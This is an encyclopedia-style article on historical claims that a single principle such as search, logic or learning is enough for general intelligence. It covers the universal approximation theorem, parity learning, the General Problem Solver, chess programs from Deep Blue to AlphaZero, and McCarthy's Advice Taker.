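# Claims that one principle is enough for general intelligence, and how they have held up

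## What it means to say that one principle is enough

In artificial intelligence (AI), a sufficiency claim is a claim that one principle or mechanism is enough to produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to act well across roughly the range of tasks humans can handle. Researchers have made such claims since the 1950s. The proposed principles include search guided by rules of thumb, deduction in formal logic, a very large store of everyday knowledge, ideal prediction, prediction of the next word in a text, scale, and the pursuit of reward. Their proponents wrote programs, founded projects and in some cases proved theorems, and they did not all mean the same thing by "enough".

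### Necessary and sufficient

To open a locked front door without force, someone has to use her key, so using the key is a necessary condition of opening the door that way. (The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*.) Using the key may not be a sufficient condition, one that guarantees the result, because somebody inside may have slid the bolt. Using a heavy enough axe is sufficient for getting through the door but not necessary, because she can get in without it.

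In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976), two of the founders of AI research, distinguished necessity from sufficiency. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores, combines and changes symbol structures that can stand for things or processes, and they proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any such system of adequate size "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". Psychologists could test necessity by studying how people think, and engineers could test sufficiency by building programs. However, the sufficiency claim implies only that a suitable organization exists, without specifying what it is.

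A sufficiency claim also needs a fixed definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six, including success at maximizing reward, adaptation to an environment and accuracy of prediction. If intelligence is defined as success at maximizing reward, then "maximizing reward is enough for intelligence" is true by definition, and the same problem arises with prediction. The range of tasks humans can do is a vaguer standard, but a principle can't meet it by definition alone.

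### Three claims in one word

The sentence "search is enough for general intelligence" can mean different things. Sufficiency in principle means that some system built on search would be generally intelligent, whether or not anybody knows how to build it. Sufficiency in practice means that a laboratory that follows a stated method, with data, time and computing power it can actually obtain, will end up with general intelligence. A third meaning is that the field already has the right kind of system and only needs more of it. This is a bold forecast, because it assumes that no further invention will be necessary.

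No number of failed programs can refute a claim of sufficiency in principle, because the next program may succeed. A single success would establish the claim. Refuting it takes an argument that covers every system of the kind, and such arguments sometimes exist. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons, an early type of neural network, cannot compute certain functions, whatever their weights. A claim of sufficiency in principle can also add little to what people already accept. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that can be specified, so anyone who thinks the brain's behaviour is computable already accepts that some program is generally intelligent. Newell and Simon knew this argument but thought their own hypothesis went far beyond it, because it specified a particular architecture.

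A failed project counts against sufficiency in practice. How much it counts depends on whether the team followed the method and had the resources that the claim assumed. Defenders can argue, sometimes correctly, that the money ran out or the computers were too slow. But each time they ask for more than the original claim allowed, the claim becomes closer to a claim of sufficiency in principle.

The claim that more of the same is enough rests on extending a curve, such as error against computing power. It is evidence against the claim if the curve flattens while the inputs keep growing, and evidence for it if the trend continues, though only as far as the quantity measured tracks general intelligence. A flattening curve can't count against a version of the claim that specifies no amount and no date. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, grants that scale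 will eventually work, then adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence".

The claim that one principle is not enough comes in the same three strengths. Saying that no system of some kind could ever be intelligent requires a proof, or something close to one. Predictions that a particular project will fail, or that a particular trend will break, require much less support, and the outcome can prove them wrong.

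### The universal approximation theorem

The distance between "one exists" and "we can get one" is easiest to see in mathematics. An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by way of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the simplest useful design a single "hidden" layer of units stands between input and output:

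$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\sigma$ is the fixed curve, $N$ is the number of hidden units, and $w_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ are the adjustable numbers.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the universal approximation theorem. If $\sigma$ is a continuous S-shaped curve, then for any continuous function on a bounded box of inputs and any tolerance, such as 0.01, some finite network of this form stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the box. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently reached a similar result. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, describes later work showing that $\sigma$ can be any continuous curve that is not a polynomial.

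*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, describes how people extend this to intelligence. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. Even if the premise is right and the function is continuous or near enough, the conclusion is still only a claim in principle, and it leaves two questions open.

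One is the size of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) works through a construction in which a network with a single input approximates a curve with a staircase. The construction divides the input range from 0 to 1 into equal steps and gives each breakpoint a hidden unit that switches from 0 to 1 when the input passes it. Each unit's output weight is the amount by which the target changed over the step ending there, so the sum equals the target's value at the last breakpoint passed. If the target never rises or falls with a slope steeper than 1, ten steps keep the error within 0.1 and a hundred keep it within 0.01.

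With more inputs, the steps become cells of a grid, and the network becomes, as Zhao observes, essentially a lookup table. For $d$ inputs, maximum steepness $\rho$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, the construction needs roughly $(\rho/\varepsilon)^d$ cells. At ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 cells, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, needs $10^{784}$.

Functions with more structure can need far fewer hidden units. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for functions without too much rapid oscillation, in a precise sense, a network of $k$ hidden units can bring the average squared error down to a constant divided by $k$, without having to cover the input space with a grid. The size of the network therefore depends on the function. Nobody has written down the function "act as an intelligent person would" or measured how fast it oscillates. Cybenko wrote that the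 paper had "focused only on existence", and strongly suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

The other open question is how to find the weights, even if a network of manageable size exists. The proof doesn't help, because Cybenko argued by contradiction, showing that an impossibility follows if there is a continuous function that no network could approximate. In practice, engineers find the weights by training the network with gradient descent. They measure its loss, a number for how badly a model predicts (lower is better), work out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, make those changes, and repeat the process many times.

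Gradient descent can fail on a problem that the network is perfectly able to represent. The standard example is parity, in which the network is given a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones in a secret selection of positions is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with ten hidden units per input bit, more than enough to represent any such rule. At around 30 bits, accuracy never rose above random guessing in any reasonable time. A guess with all but one position right agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, so the loss gives almost no information about how to improve the guess. The training examples do contain the answer, since Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, recovers the secret positions from a number of examples roughly in proportion to the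 number of bits.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a version of this for any single parity rule above a minimal size. A network with one more hidden unit than the rule has positions can compute the rule exactly. But a standard noisy form of gradient descent, started from ordinary random weights, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of positions before it makes real progress. The theorem covers only one-hidden-layer networks and a simple loss, and parity is harder to learn than most things people want a machine to learn. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) gives a result that is not limited to gradient descent. It proves that, for certain classes of functions that networks can approximate well, algorithms working from sample points cannot in general match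 the rates of improvement that approximation theory allows.

Networks evidently still learn a great deal, so these results do not settle what training can achieve on the tasks people care about. They show only that the existence of a network does not imply a way to find it. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any lack of success in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Given those explanations, no failed network could count against the theorem. That is appropriate for a theorem, but someone who defends an engineering plan in the same way is no longer making a claim about practice.

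### Unstated ingredients

In a later result on parity, Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind today's language models. The transformer computed the parity of two bits at a time, then combined the results in pairs until it reached the answer. When the training data included the correct intermediate results, a single gradient update was enough to learn the task. Without them, the paper proved, gradient-based training with slightly inaccurate gradients can remain stuck even after many steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for parity over all the input bits.

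Gradient descent was enough when the worked steps were provided, but whoever supplied them had already done the hard part, which was knowing which bits matter and how to break the problem up. A principle that works only with the right representation, data or goal also depends on whatever supplied them.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes fits the claim that one principle is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie held that a cause is at least an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit burns a house down only if there is also something flammable and no working sprinkler. That combination is sufficient but not necessary, because a dropped cigarette might also have started the fire. People usually do no harm by naming only the short circuit, but in AI the conditions they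 leave out may be the expensive part.

A system said to need only one principle can also depend on work that people did for it. Bennett points out that a problem's complexity depends on how someone represents it. A search program can't start until a person has turned the problem into symbols and permitted moves. The designer can also build the method into the system. Shoshani and Shamir note that gradient descent can learn any parity rule if the network has a sufficiently contrived structure and starting weights, which make it carry out Gaussian elimination.

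A principle could be enough for general intelligence but not for alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, because a system may be very good at reaching a goal that nobody wanted. Developers of language models set different goals at different stages of training. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data and the goal is low prediction error, or loss. They then tune the model for particular uses. Many apply reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and somebody has to decide what earns the reward.

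This objection goes too far if it counts every background condition as a missing ingredient. Every method depends on some, such as a supply of electricity, so the objection could then be used to refute any such claim. An ingredient matters when it is hard to obtain and produces much of the result that the claim credits to the principle. It must also come from outside, so an ingredient that the system produces for itself doesn't count. Kim and Suzuki removed some of the outside help. In one version of their training, the model had to build each step on its own earlier output instead of receiving the correct earlier steps, and it still learned parity quickly when given extra data to check its steps. But the loss still compared every intermediate step with the right answer, and they had chosen a network whose units were suited to combining bits in pairs.

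The seven claims below rely on different senses of the word, and some rely on more than one.

| Principle | Date | Main proponents | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search: trying possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb | 1957–1976 | Allen Newell, Herbert Simon | In principle and in practice |
| Logic: deduction from knowledge in formal sentences | 1958 | John McCarthy | In practice |
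| Knowledge: a vast store of facts about the world | 1984–1991 | Douglas Lenat, Edward Feigenbaum | In practice |
| Universal prediction: weighing every computable explanation of the data | 1964–2000 | Ray Solomonoff, Marcus Hutter | In principle |
| Next-word prediction | From 2019 | Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI | In principle and in practice |
| Scale: larger models, more data, more computing power | 2020 | Gwern Branwen, researchers at OpenAI | More of the same |
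| Reward: learning to maximize a numerical signal | 2021 | David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup, Richard Sutton | In principle, with a conjecture about practice |

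## Search and the General Problem Solver

The oldest of these claims grew out of programs that searched. In heuristic search, a program generates possible solutions and tests them, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to choose which to try next. Newell and Simon began writing such programs in 1955 with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank. Their Logic Theorist, running by the summer of 1956, found proofs in elementary symbolic logic by working backwards from a theorem to the axioms. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) described finding a proof as selective search, much like any other discovery. If discovery always has this form, one set of search methods might work for theorems, puzzles and business decisions. The team tried to write down such a set in their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

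### Means-ends analysis

In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon studied the transcript of one person who had thought aloud while solving logic problems. Simon recalled that they extracted means-ends analysis from it. In this method, the solver compares the current situation with the goal and finds a difference. It then picks an action, called an operator, that usually reduces that kind of difference. If the rules don't yet allow the action, making it possible becomes a subgoal, and the solver applies the same method to that.

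The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and three discs, which start in a pile on A with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the pile to C one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose somebody has told GPS to deal with the largest misplaced disc first.

1. The large disc is on A and should be on C. The operator that removes this difference is "move the large disc to C", but the other two discs are in the way.
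2. Clearing them becomes a subgoal. C has to stay free for the large disc, so the medium disc must go to B.
3. The small disc is on top of the medium one, which creates another subgoal. GPS moves the small disc to C, and then the medium disc to B.
4. Now the small disc is blocking C. GPS moves it to B, on top of the medium disc, and moves the large disc to C.
5. The largest misplaced disc is now the medium one. GPS moves the small disc out of the way to A, the medium disc to C, and finally the small disc to C.

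That takes seven moves, the fewest possible. With three discs there are only 27 legal positions, so a blind search would have found the answer too. With ten discs there are 59,049, and the same procedure still makes no wrong move.

Means-ends analysis works less well when reaching the goal requires moving away from it for a while. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. Halfway through, two people have to row back, which increases the difference from the goal. A program that always reduces the difference gets stuck there unless it can back up and try something else. Simon also wrote that GPS tended to burrow into a deep pit of subgoals from which the top levels of the program could not regain control.

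### What people supplied

Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, tested how general the program was by giving it eleven tasks, including the two puzzles above, measuring out water with two jugs, getting a monkey to some bananas, continuing a series of letters, parsing a sentence, proving a theorem in predicate logic and solving simple integrals. GPS solved ten. The eleventh was to cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once each, which is impossible, but GPS could only keep trying routes. The mathematician Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no route exists by counting the bridges connected to each piece of land. A walker who passes through a piece of land uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so at most two pieces of land (where the walk starts and ends) can have an odd number of bridges, but all four in Königsberg did.

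Solving ten tasks with one program was an achievement in 1969, but the tasks were small, and specialized programs were far stronger on some of them. In 1961, for instance, James Slagle's SAINT solved nearly all of a set of integrals taken mostly from university calculus examinations.

People also did much of the work before GPS started. For each task they had to describe the possible situations and the operators, specify which operators reduced which differences, and rank the differences by difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the ranking "largest disc first" is most of the solution, and anyone who understands why it works can already solve the puzzle. GPS added the bookkeeping of subgoals. In its defence, Simon mentioned schemes that let GPS build its own operators from a small set of basic ones and learn which of them mattered for which differences. These schemes reduced the help GPS needed,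 but people still had to choose how to represent the problem.

That choice can change the amount of work enormously. Saul Amarel of RCA Laboratories made it a research question in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, which examined how the formulation of a problem affects the efficiency of solving it, with missionaries and cannibals as the main example. If a program keeps track of which bank each of the six people and the boat are on, there are 128 combinations. Somebody who notices that the missionaries are interchangeable, as are the cannibals, needs only the number of each on one bank and the position of the boat, which gives 32 combinations. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a system could come up with such a formulation for itself was "still very much on the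 frontier" of research.

### The combinatorial explosion

Even with a good formulation, search grows very fast. If each position offers $B$ moves, looking $D$ moves ahead produces $B^D$ lines of play, counting one player's turn as one move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves.

| Moves ahead | All lines | With perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
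| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion |

The last column shows the best that alpha-beta pruning can do. Chess programmers adopted this method in the late 1950s, and it saves work without ever changing the answer. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It looks at a second move and discovers that the opponent can reply by winning a queen. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better for the program. If the program always happens to look at the best move first, the number of lines falls from $B^D$ to

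$$B^{\lceil D/2\rceil}+B^{\lfloor D/2\rfloor}-1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding $D/2$ up and down. At six moves this is $35^3+35^3-1$.

Perfect ordering is an ideal, since a program that could always identify the best move in advance would not need to search. Even with perfect ordering, pruning only lets a program search twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. A complete search of an 80-move game would still involve around $10^{62}$ lines.

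Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that a problem is hard because it would take a great deal of search if the solver knew nothing useful. They pointed out that strong grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, because they recognize about 50,000 patterns on the board, each of which suggests what to do. By then, many of their colleagues thought a program's competence came more from knowledge than from search, a view that later became the knowledge principle. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the dispute over search and knowledge to 1965–1980 and called it an apparent paradigm shift.

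### The two hypotheses of the Turing lecture

The lecture defined a physical symbol system as one that can store and change symbol structures, use them to designate things, and interpret them. A structure designates a thing if, given the structure, the system can affect the thing or behave in a way that depends on it. The system interprets a structure that stands for a process by carrying out that process. Newell and Simon added some technical conditions, for example that a symbol can designate any structure and that the system has practically unlimited room for structures. They said that all general-purpose computers strongly resemble such systems, and that a machine defined by the programming language LISP is closer still.

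In Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, "general intelligent action" meant action of the same scope as people's, within some limits of speed and complexity. The sufficiency claim was only that a large enough system "can be organized further" to act in this way, so it covers even a large computer with no useful programs. The hypothesis therefore offers little guidance for building anything. Newell and Simon compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for but did not identify the particular germ.

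The lecture's other proposal, the heuristic search hypothesis, was that symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one passes a test for being a solution. They have to search selectively because their time and computing power are limited.

Neither hypothesis says that search is enough for general intelligence. Newell and Simon said that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no vital principle that makes things alive, and that no single elementary thing accounts for intelligence in all its forms. The claim that search is enough comes from their programme as a whole, and especially from their 1957 predictions of how soon it would succeed.

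The main evidence in the lecture was the large number of working programs. Few performed like experts. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. Programs for vision, speech and robotics were far below human level. The working programs are decent evidence that people can organize a symbol system to do any one of many tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can organize one system to do all of them.

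Psychology provided further support, mainly for the claim that symbols are necessary. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had said that a theory should predict how a person handles a given task and explain which processes the person uses. By 1975, programs modelled some of what people reported while thinking aloud.

In the lecture, Newell and Simon also counted the lack of specific rival theories as evidence for their hypothesis. They argued that neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that both were so vague that one could easily translate them into information processing. This is a fair criticism of the two theories but weak support for the hypothesis, because a better rival might not have been developed yet. Neural networks, which researchers had been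 building since the 1950s, were already a partly developed rival. Interest in them collapsed after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book but came back strongly in the 1980s.

### Grounding and non-symbolic processing

Critics have asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a pure symbol system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem and argued that some symbols must get their meaning from perception. That same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for building intelligence up from sensing and acting, using the world itself as the model.

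The AI researcher Nils Nilsson replied to these critics in 2007. On grounding, he argued that Newell and Simon had required it from the start, because designation requires a connection between a structure and the thing it stands for. This is a correct reading of the lecture, but GPS didn't meet the requirement, and somebody still had to build that connection. When GPS "moved" a disc, no physical disc was involved, and only the people reading the output connected its symbols to real discs.

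The other objection was that much of perception and skilled movement seems to rely on continuous quantities, or on large networks of weights that don't individually represent anything. Nilsson conceded more to this objection, accepting that intelligent machines would need non-symbolic processing and that some people would see this as weakening the claim that symbols are sufficient. But Nilsson didn't see it as a reason to doubt that computers could be intelligent.

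How much the concession weakens the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol system. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, which manipulate symbols at the lowest level. If that is enough, the networks support the hypothesis, but then it means little more than that a computer can be intelligent, and Newell and Simon meant to claim much more. If symbols have to designate things in the way the lecture described, it is doubtful whether the inner workings of a neural network qualify. If they don't, the success of neural networks counts against the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, but the claim that they are sufficient remains neither proved nor refuted.

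### The predictions of 1957

On November 14, 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the speech jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and the blog Conversable Economist quotes it at length. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, then told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The last prediction is often quoted only in part, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein give more of the wording.

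| Predicted within ten years | By the end of 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules forbid it | No; programs played at amateur level | Deep Blue beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996; AI systems settled much more famous problems in 2026 |
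| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hardly; a few experimental pieces existed | In 1997 an audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | No | Common in the study of thinking and memory, but not in psychology as a whole |

All four predictions failed on their dates, though the one about music is arguable because "accepted by critics" is so vague. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked for the source of the chess prediction, Simon called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, recalled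 in *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, that he had explained the missed predictions "not entirely convincingly".

In Simon's defense, many educated people in 1957 would have said that a computer could never do these things, and his predictions about chess and mathematics eventually came true. But the speech was about how soon they would come true. Simon inferred from the programs of 1957 that ten years would be enough, and chess took forty. His reasons were also only partly right, since the successes needed a great deal that the early programs didn't contain.

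In 1960, Simon also forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, thought that people often exaggerate this forecast, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. However, comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so even if machines can do every job, people may keep doing those where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon's expectation therefore softens his forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

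### Deep Blue

Chess mattered so much because some of the founders of AI believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human intellect. Newell and Simon expected success to come from selective search, similar to how a grandmaster thinks. In 1975 they called brute-force search much less promising than it had once seemed, although nothing in theory ruled it out.

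The engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu took that direction anyway. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu wrote that one of the original goals was to see what would happen if a machine in the class of Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, became a thousand times faster. The result was IBM's Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½.

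In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) disagreed about why Deep Blue had won. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculating ability, while Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata gave most of the credit to knowledge. Deep Blue's speed had doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996. After pruning, it considered an average of four or five continuations per move, so doubling the speed added only roughly half a move of depth. Yet grandmasters saw a clear change in how it played. Simon and Munakata attributed this to a large library of openings, better evaluation of positions, and the ability to weigh features according to the kind of position. IBM's engineers had indeed rebuilt the evaluation between the two matches, increasing it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000.

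The argument is convincing about Deep Blue's improvement from 1996 to 1997. It doesn't show that knowledge explains most of the machine's strength, because the 1996 version was already enormously fast and had won a game against Kasparov. Simon also had a stake in the answer because he had doubted brute force in print. The fairest reading is that Deep Blue needed both knowledge and speed, and that speed mattered more than Newell and Simon had expected in 1975.

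Deep Blue's chess knowledge came mostly from people. Engineers wrote the features with advice from grandmasters, and none of that work would have helped it play another game. Simon and Munakata saw this as the next obstacle. They wrote that human programmers could not keep supplying patterns for complex tasks, so programs would have to learn them. They pointed out that Samuel's checkers program had already improved its evaluations through experience in the 1950s.

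### AlphaZero and learned search

Twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which learned its own chess knowledge. It combined a search with a neural network that did two jobs. For any position, the network estimated how promising each move was, and also how the game was likely to end. At each step of the search, AlphaZero followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

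$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of trying move $a$ in position $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and $c$ controls how much it explores. At first the search follows the network's estimates. As a move is tried more often, the second term shrinks and the move's average result counts for more.

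The network started with random weights, so its early suggestions were useless. AlphaZero played against itself, and after each game, training shifted the network's move estimates towards the moves that the search had preferred, and its predictions towards the actual result. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so learning from those choices improved the network, which made later searches stronger.

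AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games on about 5,000 of Google's specialized processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also mastered shogi and Go using the same method.

Learning thus gave programs the selectivity that Newell and Simon had attributed to grandmasters, a sense of which few moves deserve attention. Programmers had tried for decades to code this sense by hand. In Go, which has far more possible moves than chess and where it is much harder to see who is winning, their hand-coded programs had never come close to professional level. Learning also made the knowledge easy to replace, since a new game required a new training run instead of new experts.

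Learning did not make search unnecessary. In 2017 DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, with and without search. The full system had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%. In chess, a 2024 DeepMind experiment came closer to doing without search. A network trained on millions of positions reached grandmaster level in fast online games by picking moves without looking ahead. But its training labels were evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search.

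People still gave AlphaZero the exact rules and a clear definition of winning. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, learned its own model of how a game would develop and searched inside that model instead of relying on supplied rules. It matched AlphaZero at board games and played 57 Atari video games, but it still needed a real game to practise on and a score to aim for. In his essay on the "bitter lesson", from the same year, Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from growing computing power.

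More recent systems use a language model as the generator. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system from 2024, searched for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. In AlphaEvolve, from 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Both systems work by generating and testing, with a far better generator than Newell and Simon had.

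The test is still the harder part to supply outside games, proofs and programs. Simon's example of an ill-structured problem in 1957 was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. A language model can now draft a good policy in seconds, but no program can verify that it is good the way Lean verifies a proof. For this kind of work, developers often train a second model on people's ratings and use its scores as the test.

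## Logic and the Advice Taker

GPS could use only what people had written into its tables in a fixed format. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, wanted a program that anybody could improve just by telling it something. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed such a program, the Advice Taker. It would hold its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, deduce from them what to do, and then do it. Even its heuristics would be sentences, whereas Newell, Simon and Shaw had built the Logic Theorist's heuristics into its code.

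McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights of features that Samuel had chosen, but no program of the time could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy attributed this to the way programs stored what they learned. In a neural network or machine code, a small change in an idea may require a large and obscure change in the numbers, but in a language it may require only one new sentence. He therefore argued that a program can learn only what it is capable of being told. Once people could tell the program facts, they might be able to tell it how to learn.

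Facts also have practical advantages over orders. Unlike orders, they can be given in any sequence, so afterthoughts are easy to add. The person adding a fact needs to know little about what the program already contains, and the new fact can combine with old ones to give conclusions that nobody wrote down. By McCarthy's test, a program had common sense if it worked out, without prompting, enough of the obvious consequences of its knowledge and of each new fact.

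### From the desk to the airport

In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the car is at home too. The premises, numbered up to 16, first state where things are: `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)` and `at(airport, county)`. They also state that if one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third, and that the home is walkable and the county is drivable. Others give rules for walking and driving, the goal `want(at(I, airport))`, and general rules for joining actions into a plan and carrying it out.

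The deduction then runs roughly as follows:

1. The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so a person at the desk can walk to the car.
2. Walking there would make `at(I, car)` true.
3. The home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, and the car is at home. A person at the car can therefore drive from home to the airport.
4. Driving there would make `at(I, airport)` true.
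5. Walking and then driving therefore leads from the desk to the airport. Since the person wants to be at the airport, the program concludes `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, and this conclusion sets off the action.

Each step is easy once the premises are on one list, but picking them out from everything else the program knows is harder. McCarthy wrote that any intelligence in the Advice Taker would lie in the procedures that choose the premises, not in the routine that makes the deductions. He planned to file facts under the goals they help with. The program would find the rules for walking and driving under the goal of being somewhere, and the rules for combining actions under the more general heading of wanting anything at all. McCarthy left the details to another paper. Even the original proposal therefore needed more than deduction, and much depended on whether formal sentences could also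 guide the choice of premises.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

McCarthy presented the paper at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that it belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed founding. He objected to the rule that chains `at` relations together. If "at" means "right next to", as it seems to in "at the desk", chaining enough of these relations would put everything next to everything else. Bar-Hillel also doubted that "walk to your car" follows from the premises in any serious sense, because a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the example ignores the departure time and the car's speed.

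Bar-Hillel's main objection was that even a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the ones it needed. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

McCarthy answered that `at` only labelled the relation between a place and a larger place containing it, and that the example was meant for thinking about kinds of reasoning, not for planning real journeys. The logic was supposed to be faultless, but nobody could guarantee that the premises were true. McCarthy also explained why the premises did not include "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". A machine would need such a sentence for every pair of places, or about half a million sentences for a thousand places, and people plainly don't remember them all.

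These are good answers to the smaller objections, but McCarthy offered no solution to the problem of relevance. He conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, and predicted that this would be easy to provide because the conceptual difficulties already arose in the simple example. The main disagreement was over how easy it would be, and Bar-Hillel turned out to be right. More than thirty years later, McCarthy (1989) wrote that expressing common sense in formal terms "has proved very difficult", though he also complained that far too few scientists were working on it.

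### The case for logic

The 1958 paper lists features that a system would need "at least", but it does not guarantee that logic produces intelligence. The claim that logic is enough in practice comes from logicism, the plan that McCarthy and others pursued over the next three decades. They planned to express both what people know and advice about using it in formal logic, and to rely on deduction for most of the rest.

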